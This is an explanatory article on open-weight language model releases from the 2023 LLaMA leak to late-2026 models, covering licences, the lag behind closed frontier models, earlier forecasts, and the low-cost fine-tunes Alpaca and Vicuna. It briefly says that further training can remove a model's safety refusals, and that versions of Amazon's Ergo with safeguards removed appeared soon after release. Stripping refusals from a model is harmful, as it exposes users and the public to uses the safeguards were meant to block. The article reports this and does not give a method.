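# Open-weight AI releases and the lead of frontier developers, from the Llama leak to Qwen and DeepSeek

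## Weights, training and what a lead means

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code and can operate other software. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked to the public in early 2023. Meta has since published weights deliberately, as have the French company Mistral, the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and, more recently, OpenAI and Amazon. The developers with the strongest models at the end of 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) sell access to their best systems without releasing the weights. A rival with less money can take a published model and continue from where its developer stopped, so these releases affect how long a leading developer can stay ahead.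 How much they matter depends partly on what "ahead" means, since people use the word for several different gaps.

### What the weights are

A language model is a long calculation. The software turns text into a row of numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, similarly defines AI weights as the values that a model learns in training and that its architecture needs to turn an input into an output. The architecture is the plan of the calculation. It takes fairly little code to write, and the weights make up nearly all of a model's size. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026,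 *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), a little over half a byte per parameter, and fits on an ordinary hard disk.

Running such a model is harder than storing it, because the weights have to be held in fast memory. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the model Amazon released on 1 December 2026, lists the smallest official version at 626 gigabytes and the minimum hardware as four or eight current data-centre graphics cards, depending on the type. Ergo is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the weights to process each token, in this case 55 billion out of 1.1 trillion. This reduces the arithmetic but saves very little memory. Smaller models need less hardware. Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

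### Pretraining and post-training

The weights start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, and at each position the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of one in two gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. For a large model this occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months, and it is usually the most expensive part of the project. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world but makes a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

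Post-training turns that pretrained model into something people want to use. Developers typically train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training changes the same weights as pretraining, but with different material and usually at lower cost. A developer can also make a new model by post-training an existing one further. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3 with more reinforcement learning for coding, 3D creation, financial research and long-running agent tasks (jobs with many steps that the model works through by itself). The parameter count stayed at 2.8 trillion, and the new model was on sale about three months after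 the old one.

Developers also use post-training to teach a model what to refuse. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave Muse Spark Open an extra round of safety post-training before publishing it. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, and that training can remove the refusals.

### What a holder of the weights can do

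A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's products or an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers and receive text back. The customer never has the weights. The developer sets the price, can turn a customer away, and can change or retire the model.

"Closed" describes a model rather than a company. Shortly before Meta released Muse Spark Open, it launched a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). A closed model can also become open. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closed when it appeared on Moonshot's API on 23 October 2026, but Moonshot promised to release the full weights by 4 November (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and did so on time.

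Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's consent or knowledge. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, the technology newsletter Interconnected pointed out that anyone with enough computing power could now use it "without interacting with its maker". Willison found seven providers already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Releasing weights can also limit the effect of commercial agreements. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API on its cloud. But GeekWire reported that Amazon immediately announced it would offer the new models on its own cloud, the first time it had offered anything from OpenAI.

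Anyone who holds the weights can also alter the model. One day after Ergo's release, KIberblick found versions without its safeguards on Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights. Amazon's licence forbids such versions.

Some closed developers also let customers retrain their models to some extent. Amazon (2025) went quite far with Nova Forge, which lets companies mix their own data into its Nova models early in training. This may give customers much of what they want, but they still have to train inside Amazon's service and depend on Amazon to keep it running. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can train it for any purpose on any machines it can rent, including to build a product that competes with Moonshot's.

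The holder can also keep the model forever, because no developer has a practical way to recall copies from other people's disks. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models allowed it to restrict use remotely. It is hard to see how Google would do that to a copy on a server it cannot reach, and it released Gemma 4 on ordinary open-source terms. The downloaded copy stays as it was on the day of release, so it falls behind if the developer improves the model and does not publish the result.

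### Open weights and open source

People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. In software, source code is what a programmer needs to understand and change a program. Weights let a developer change a model, but they don't show how it was made. The Open Source Initiative therefore requires an open-source AI system to come with its parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This definition, which dates from October 2024, does not require the data itself (BigDATAwire, 2024). Lambert, who has helped build open models at the research institute Ai2, counts a model as open source only if the data comes with it.

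The best-known models, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, count as open-weight under either test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found none that came with the data recipe the Open Source Initiative asks for. That requirement is in the Initiative's 2024 definition for AI, though Mozilla prints the older, ten-point definition for software next to this result. Some projects do publish everything, including Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, with much but not all of their data public. Without the data recipe, a rival who downloads Kimi K3 can build on it but cannot repeat the training run that produced it, or work out from the files alone which data made it good.

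### Licences

The licence determines what others may legally do with published weights. Permissive licences allow almost anything. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses for its models, lets users copy, modify, distribute, sublicense and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is similar but adds an explicit patent grant. Meta released its Muse Glimmer model under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*.

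Other developers attach conditions to their licences, and revenue thresholds are probably the most important. A company that sells access to Ergo over an API needs a separate contract with Amazon once its revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. KIberblick stresses that Amazon counts the total revenue of the company and its affiliates, not just what they earn from Ergo, so a large group needs a contract from the start even if its hosting business is small. A firm that only uses Ergo inside its own product, such as for customer support, has no such obligation.

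Branding conditions require widely used or high-revenue products to display the model's name. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for Kimi K2, added one such clause to the MIT text. Moonshot's license for K3 also has one, which requires any product with more than 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue to show the name "Kimi K3" on its interface. Lambert remarks that branding clauses have largely never stuck. Use restrictions prohibit certain purposes or attach duties to them. Amazon, for example, requires human oversight wherever Ergo contributes to consequential decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law.

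On paper, the K3 terms restrict commercial use by Moonshot's larger competitors but not by small ones. A small company may train K3 further and sell the result. A company that already sells model access and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must reach an agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3 or models derived from it. Courts have tested few such clauses.

### Three kinds of lead

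The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. One developer's lead over another can be measured in points on a named test, or in months since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best.

Writers on AI use "the lead" for at least three gaps. The first is the lead of the first developer over the second, which matters most to those two companies. The second is the lead of the closed frontier over the best open-weight model, and its length in time is the lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days on 3 December 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The third is the lead of the leading developers over the wider field, meaning the many companies, universities and governments that could not pay to pretrain a comparable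 model.

The table uses four invented developers to show how these gaps can change independently. A has the best model in the world and B the second best, and both keep their weights closed. C publishes the best open-weight model. D belongs to the wider field and at first relies on a weak model of its own. Every developer improves at A's pace except where the table records a change. The figures are A's lead in months.

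| Event | Over B (second developer) | Over C (best open-weight model) | Over D (wider field) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 3 | 9 | 24 |
| D drops its own model and spends a month adapting C's | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| C publishes a much stronger model and D adapts that | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B makes a breakthrough and keeps it closed | 1 | 4 | 5 |

In the first step, D gains fourteen months by starting to use the best open model, which is no closer to the frontier than before. When C then publishes a stronger model, C and D both close in on A. B doesn't move, because its own model is better than C's and it has no reason to start from a weaker one. In the last step, the gap at the top narrows without any help from open weights. Someone who looked only at D could report after two steps that most of A's lead had gone, even though the gap between A and B hadn't changed.

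Real scores diverge in the same way. When Amazon (2026) released Ergo's weights, it published a comparison with a dozen other models, and two of the tests give very different results for how the models compare. Mistral serves here as a rough proxy for the wider field.

| Lead, in points | DeepSWE (software engineering) | Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific work) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 4.0 | 2.3 |
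| Claude Fable 5.2 over Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | −2.7 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 over Mistral Large 4 | 16.1 | 67.1 |

The best open-weight model beat every closed model in the comparison on the software test. It scored about half as much as the leader on the science test, where Mistral scored close to zero. Anthropic and OpenAI were within a few points of each other on both tests. Amazon ran these tests itself and included no Google model, so the order at the top is less certain than the decimal scores make it appear. A given gap in points also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. Scores like these cover only released models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case their real lead is longer than the public one.

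### Main releases, 2023 to 2026

The dates up to August 2026 come mostly from Lambert, and the last three from Meta, Raschka and Amazon.

- February 2023: LLaMA (Meta), meant for approved researchers and leaked soon afterwards
- July 2023: Llama 2 (Meta), with a licence that allowed commercial use
- September 2023: Mistral 7B, the first model from Mistral
- December 2023: Mixtral (Mistral), a mixture of experts
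- April 2024: Llama 3 (Meta)
- May 2024: DeepSeek V2
- July 2024: Llama 3.1 (Meta), with 405 billion parameters in its largest version
- September 2024: Qwen2.5 (Alibaba)
- December 2024: DeepSeek V3
- January 2025: DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers
- April 2025: Qwen3 (Alibaba)
- July 2025: Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) and GLM-4.5 (Zhipu, also known as Z.ai)
- August 2025: gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weight models in more than five years
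- February 2026: GLM-5 (Zhipu)
- July 2026: Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI)
- August 2026: GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) and Muse Glimmer (Meta)
- 15 October 2026: Muse Spark Open (Meta)
- 4 November 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI)
- 1 December 2026: Ergo (Amazon)

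## What forecasters before 2023 expected leading labs to do with their weights

At the end of 2022, the strongest language models looked likely to stay on their developers' servers. OpenAI, Google and its sister company DeepMind had not released the weights of their largest recent models, and open copies of GPT-3 had appeared about two years after the original. But few people had forecast how long this would last. Much of the earlier writing on openness is about what developers should do, or whether AI systems could use each other's knowledge at all. Three expectations should be kept separate: that the leaders would keep their best models closed, that developers just behind them would publish theirs, and that secrecy would give the leaders a long head start.

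### Whether AI projects could share what they had learned

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. One crux was whether projects could use each other's work, because one project could pull far ahead if improvements stayed inside the system that made them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, argued that projects mostly couldn't share their work this way. Two programs that had each learned what an apple is would store the concept in incompatible forms, and the problem would be worse if their designs differed. Someone writing a new program would therefore find it easier to gather raw data and repeat the learning. "You will not buy any preprocessed cognitive content", he wrote, and trained weights are a clear example of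 such content.

Yudkowsky offered this as a description of AI in 2008 and left it to others to argue that things would change. He made an exception for systems with the same architecture, which might exchange learned content "with a fair amount of work". He did not discuss whether companies would choose to publish their trained systems.

Hanson (2008) argued in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible styles and then settle on a few standards, after which groups that share improvements beat those that work alone. In his closing post, he found it "pretty hard to imagine one AI project zooming vastly ahead of others" if developers mostly used common architectures and content. He added that information leaks and shared sources would limit the inequality between projects.

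Hanson's predictions about sharing held up better, while Yudkowsky was closer on where the content would come from. Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and pointed to Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, as a possible start for a sharing community. Pretraining is much closer to the approach he dismissed than to Cyc. But Yudkowsky also thought that cheaper computing would make it easier for everyone to do their own learning. Computing did get cheaper, but developers used so much more of it that repeating the learning became the expensive part, which is why a finished set of weights is worth importing.

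When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, whose members share genes only with each other. Open weights let developers get around this barrier, because anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets its architecture along with the weights and has nothing to translate. Combining K3's weights with those of a differently built model would still be difficult.

### Bostrom on openness and close races

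In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. His answer depends largely on how fast AI would move from roughly human ability to far beyond it. His argument concerns how large a lead could become and shouldn't count as a forecast of whether labs would publish their weights.

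The founding of OpenAI in 2015 made openness a more immediate question. Elon Musk, one of its founders, said that year that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". In *Clopen AI* (2016), Krakovna noted that people in AI safety disagreed about this and that many feared a concentration of power. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered Musk's argument but wrote that openness would make the race "more closely competitive", because developers with the same algorithms or code would differ mainly in their computing power and data. If a leader needed six months to add safety controls to a finished system but had a shorter lead, stopping to do that work would let a less careful developer overtake it.

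A small model in Bostrom's notes shows how secrecy helps large groups. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a constant rate *r* per year. In *y* years, a lone researcher finds a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers finds a particular idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed. Bostrom gives no numbers, but with ten researchers and *ry* = 0.1, for example, *q*/*p* is about 6.6. The group is then nearly 13,000 times as likely to succeed if every project must find five ideas by itself, but only 6.6 times as likely if four of the five are public. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out computing costs.

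His definition of openness covers source code, platforms, algorithms and scientific ideas. He also discusses data, but has no separate category for trained weights. He expected differences in computation and data to still separate developers who had the same code. Weights carry the results of that computation and data, so a company that publishes a strong model gives away more than the developers in his main scenario do.

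Bostrom described most leading developers as having "a high but not maximal degree of openness" and did not predict that they would become closed. He said they had selfish reasons to stay open, because good researchers want to publish and a company can profit from products that become more valuable when its software is free. He also considered a project that would "start out open and then switch to a closed development policy", which is roughly what OpenAI later did. He raised this as an option and noted a drawback, which is that openness a developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

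### OpenAI moves from publishing to selling access

OpenAI made a clearer prediction about its own plans, writing in its Charter (2018) that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The prediction concerned research publication in general, and OpenAI was still publishing most of its research at the time.

The first prominent test was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI initially released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. According to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it released a 355-million-parameter version in May, and later versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. The company said it had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*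 (2023) recounts that the whole process took nine months. By the end of 2019 anyone could download OpenAI's best language model, although people often cite GPT-2 as the moment the company stopped releasing its models openly.

GPT-3 is much better evidence. OpenAI described the 175-billion-parameter model in a paper in May 2020, then sold access through an API and kept the weights. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named this practice and argued for it. A developer offers "controlled, arm's length interactions" with a system instead of copies, so that it can restrict what customers do and stop them from modifying the model. Shevlane called this an "emerging paradigm" but did not predict how many developers would adopt it.

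Inspur in China and AI21 Labs in Israel did copy OpenAI by putting large models behind APIs. AI21 had earlier timed the release of a GPT-2-like model to match OpenAI's schedule out of respect for OpenAI's researchers, though it didn't share their view of the danger. Google withheld its LaMDA and PaLM models. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that ethical concerns were "the single most important reason" for such decisions, and acknowledged that this can sound like public relations.

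### The open models that already existed

Other developers reacted by publishing. By the end of 2022 there were several large models whose weights outsiders could get.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | EleutherAI, a volunteer research group | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone |
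| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Researchers, with approval |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international collaboration | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu | August 2022 | 130 billion | Applicants, with approval |
| Stable Diffusion (images) | Stability AI | August 2022 | About 1 billion | Anyone |

Meta and BigScience both presented their models as a response to the leading labs' secrecy. Meta's researchers said restricted access had made it harder to study how language models work and to reduce their bias and toxicity. BigScience said universities, non-profits and small companies could hardly create or even use such models, and it wanted "to change this status quo".

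The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion spread much faster than any of the language models. It came out about four months after OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Stability AI had planned to offer a hosted version before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. Training it took roughly a sixth of the computation that GPT-3 had needed, on chips that were up to six times as efficient. Forecasters would have expected closed models to keep their lead for years if they extrapolated from GPT-3, but only for a short time if they extrapolated from image models.

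### Cottier's study of GPT-3 and its successors

Ben Cottier made the most explicit forecasts of the period in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted some 30 experts. He studied nine models, including GPT-3. Seven of them were "GPT-3-like", meaning broadly that they had a similar design and used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations in training.

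DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3 to be released, came 23 months after the paper. EleutherAI had also tried, but its GPT-NeoX-20B used only about a sixth of GPT-3's training computation and performed significantly worse. Keeping GPT-3 closed therefore delayed the wider field by about two years but did little to stop a rival with its own computers and experts.

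The 23-month estimate may be too short. Cottier counted OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3 because it scored only about 2% worse on average across 14 benchmarks. In January 2023 he added a note accepting that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. GLM-130B, which he thought was probably better than GPT-3, came out 27 months after it.

Cottier concluded that computing power was the main obstacle for followers and expertise the second. He estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million, and that OPT-175B's cost $1.7 million. Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals were about $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. Better chips, published methods and free software explain much of the drop. DeepMind and Google already had the resources they needed, and mainly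 lacked the insight that such large models would be so useful. The GPT-3 paper gave them that insight, and keeping the weights secret could not undo this.

In *Publication decisions for large language models* (2022), Cottier wrote that publishing weights "probably did not significantly accelerate development of new, more advanced models". Open copies such as OPT-175B and BLOOM came too late to help Google or DeepMind, which already had better models. He guessed that these two would speed up progress on practical applications by half a month, with a range of zero to two months. He thought earlier publication would not have changed much either, because anyone training a new model would still have needed the computers and the people.

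Cottier considered published details more important. Every developer in the study had disclosed its model's architecture and its hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as how much each step changes the weights. He estimated that knowing all the hyperparameters saved a follower about 8% of the computing cost. Published training code for GPT-3 would have saved EleutherAI about two months and Meta about two weeks. Many of these figures are educated guesses, and he warned that he was generalising from a few cases in one narrow domain.

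His forecasts were as follows:

- The three top language-model developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become "more closed on average" (70% confidence). He expected them to protect their lead and their intellectual property, and to avoid regulation and misuse.
- Google would openly publish fewer of its best language models (65%).
- For five years, at least one developer able to match the best results within a year would be "motivated to diffuse capabilities on purpose" (70%). He named Meta as a candidate, while noting that it had taken about two years to match GPT-3.
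- Less wealthy groups would continue to resent their lack of access (80%), and so would press that developer to publish.
- The front-runners would have "a lead of more than two years" over other actors in the ability to produce the best model of the day. He gave no probability for this and did not say who would fall on which side of the gap.

He also thought it more likely than not that this kind of openness would shrink greatly after the five years. Either the leaders would be too far ahead for anyone to replicate their work, or the remaining open developers would decide that publishing had become too dangerous.

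### How the expectations turned out

OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed, as did Anthropic, which has since joined them at the front. OpenAI also withheld more technical detail than Cottier's cases would have suggested, leaving the model's size, training method and hardware out of its GPT-4 report in March 2023. Whether the leaders became more closed "on average" is less clear, because OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 and Google has published several generations of Gemma. These open models are weaker than the companies' best but stronger than anything either company had kept secret in 2022. Cottier's prediction about the top models was correct, as was OpenAI's prediction about its own behavior. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made no predictions that could be checked.

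Cottier's forecast about near-leaders has also held so far, with a year left to run: Raschka's 93-day lag is well within Cottier's one-year limit. Meta did become an important publisher, but the best open models now come from China, which Cottier did not predict. He imagined a well-funded developer publishing out of sympathy for academics and small companies, or because it came to agree with them. That fits the release of OPT-175B better than releases by a company with a product to sell. He also left leaks out of the study because they didn't seem to have mattered yet. Stable Diffusion had already leaked by then, and Meta's LLaMA leaked a few months later. Hanson had allowed for leaks in 2008, though he meant leaks of information in general.

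The expectation of a long lead was the least accurate, at least if "lead" means the time before outsiders can use a comparable model. That took about two years for GPT-3 and now takes months on many measures. But Cottier's two-year figure was about who could *produce* the best model. Downloading Kimi K3 doesn't enable anyone to pretrain such a model, so his forecast may still be true of universities and small companies. It is plainly false of Moonshot, but he had already allowed for one open developer within a year of the frontier, so this doesn't contradict the rest of what he expected.

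Gopher had shown that closed weights were unlikely to keep a company as capable as DeepMind from catching up for long. The more doubtful part of Cottier's argument is that followers training new models would gain little from existing weights. He was thinking mostly of developers who pretrain each new model themselves, as those in his case studies did. A follower who starts from a published model avoids much of the computing cost that Cottier identified as the main obstacle.

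## The 2023 leak of Meta's Llama weights

In early 2023, developers behind the frontier got a much better starting point, although Meta had not intended most of them to have it. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, presented a language model in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a noncommercial licence. About a week later, the weights leaked and anyone could download them.

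LLaMA was unusually good for its size, mostly because Meta trained it on so much text. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large model of the same quality. They trained the two smaller versions on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, all from publicly available data. They reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks despite being less than a tenth the size, and that the 65-billion-parameter version was competitive with DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM.

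"Competitive" slightly overstated Llama's performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores about 25%. The scores below are all from Touvron and colleagues, who took the last one from earlier work.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU score (%) | Access to the weights before the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 33.6 | Anyone |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 43.9 | Closed |
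| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 46.9 | Approved researchers |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 63.4 | Approved researchers |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 67.5 | Closed |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 69.3 | Closed |
| OpenAI's code-davinci-002 | Undisclosed | 77.4 | Closed |

LLaMA-65B was far ahead of GPT-NeoX-20B, but 14 points behind a model that OpenAI already offered through its API.

### How the weights got out

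On Friday 3 March someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the anonymous message board 4chan. A torrent lets people download a file from each other's computers, so there is no central server to switch off. CyberScoop reported that someone asked Meta to add the torrent link to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, the code-hosting site. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, no major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked this way before.

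The most detailed account comes from an independent researcher known online as shawwn (2023), who helped spread the files. The leaker had accidentally included their personal download link from Meta. Shawwn found it in the half-finished torrent, used it to fetch the models directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second, and publicized it. Meta disabled the link within two hours. About 90 minutes later, shawwn had put a copy of the models on a Cloudflare storage service that charges nothing for downloads, and thousands of people probably used it. Shawwn believed that the leaker was an outsider whom Meta had approved for access and that Meta could identify them from the link.

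Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. It also began sending takedown requests. In the best documented one, dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove shawwn's download script for copyright infringement. GitHub disabled the script and all its copies, 403 repositories in total. By then the weights had been circulating for more than two weeks, and a notice to GitHub could not affect the torrent.

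The political reaction took longer. On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company should have expected the weights to spread (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They complained that LLaMA would write a message impersonating someone's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered offering an API instead. Their examples of actual misuse were mild. People had used LLaMA to automate Tinder conversations, and a Stanford chatbot built on it had given false and troubling answers. The senators also accepted that open models help safety research and competition. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach", VentureBeat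 reported.

The senators had a good point that the leak was predictable. To use invented numbers, if each of 300 approved recipients had a 1% chance of passing the weights on, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Careful vetting can't do much when the developer wants hundreds of users and a single leak is permanent.

### LLaMA on ordinary computers

Early users of Llama were disappointed. Shawwn blamed much of this on the settings in Meta's sample code, which made the model choose words too randomly and did nothing to stop it from repeating itself. With different settings, it seemed close to GPT-3. Llama had not yet had post-training, so a user had to write "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" instead of asking what the theory was.

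Memory was another obstacle, because at the usual two bytes per weight, the smallest LLaMA needs about 13 gigabytes and the largest about 130. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published *llama.cpp* (2023), a program for running LLaMA on an Apple laptop without a separate graphics card. It rounds each weight so that it fits in four bits instead of sixteen. This technique, called quantization, usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Gerganov wrote that he had "hacked" the program together in an evening and didn't know whether it worked correctly.

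Willison (2023) got the smallest model running the next day from a file of just 4 gigabytes, as he described in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*. He recorded in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that within two more days other people had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, at ten seconds per token, and on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. A day later someone managed one second per token on an older phone. In April Justine Tunney (2023) described a change by volunteers that let the program load the weights 100 times faster and with half the memory.

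All of this let far more people experiment with LLaMA, though it did not make the model more capable. The same software could also run later models. In *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, Willison wrote that it was hard to overstate Gerganov's influence on models that people run themselves.

### Post-training for a few hundred dollars

On 13 March a Stanford group turned the smallest LLaMA model, LLaMA-7B, into an assistant called *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then trained the model on these examples for three hours on eight data-centre GPUs, for less than $100. Five members of the group compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written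 them. They preferred Alpaca's in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89.

The model's developers ran this small test themselves, mostly on everyday tasks such as writing emails. They also found that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the capital had changed decades earlier. They soon withdrew the public demo, citing the hosting cost and weak content filters.

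Another technique, low-rank adaptation, reduced the hardware needed for such training. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *LoRA* (2021), leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. Language models store most of their weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA trains a tall thin matrix *B* and a short wide matrix *A*, and the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, they contain 65,536 numbers in total, compared with nearly 17 million in *W*. On GPT-3, LoRA trained up to 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, used a third of the memory, and performed about as well on the researchers' tests.

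Soon after Stanford published Alpaca, the programmer Eric Wang used LoRA to repeat its training within hours on a single RTX 4090 gaming graphics card. LoRA also let people share their changes to the model as small separate files, without copying Meta's weights.

A team from Berkeley and four other universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team trained LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The training took a day on eight GPUs and cost about $300. The team then asked GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693, and GPT-4 rated its answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. The team's headline was "90%* ChatGPT Quality", with the asterisk leading to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The team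 also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code.

These budgets leave out nearly all the total cost, because Meta had already paid for pretraining. Touvron and colleagues reported the GPU time for each final run. The table converts it to dollars at $2 per GPU-hour, shawwn's figure for the rental price at the time.

| Derived model | Cost to its makers | Base model | Meta's GPU-hours for the base model | Approximate value |
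|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Under $600, including data | LLaMA-7B | 82,432 | $165,000 |
| Vicuna | About $300, with free data | LLaMA-13B | 135,168 | $270,000 |

Training the 65-billion-parameter model took about a million GPU-hours, worth about $2 million. The whole project used 2,048 GPUs for around five months, which would be about $15 million at the same hourly price. The larger figure is a better estimate of what a follower saved, since a company repeating the work would also have to pay for failed runs and experiments.

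### "We have no moat"

In May, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) published a leaked internal Google memo written in response to these events. Patel and Ahmad added that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. "Moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's word for an advantage that protects a business from competitors.

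Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI would win the race, because open developers were improving faster than either. He wrote that Google's models were still slightly better, but volunteers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. Customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. Secrecy would not help much, because researchers kept changing companies and taking what they knew with them. Sernau thought Meta was the one clear winner, because people all over the world were improving its architecture for free. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some small models.

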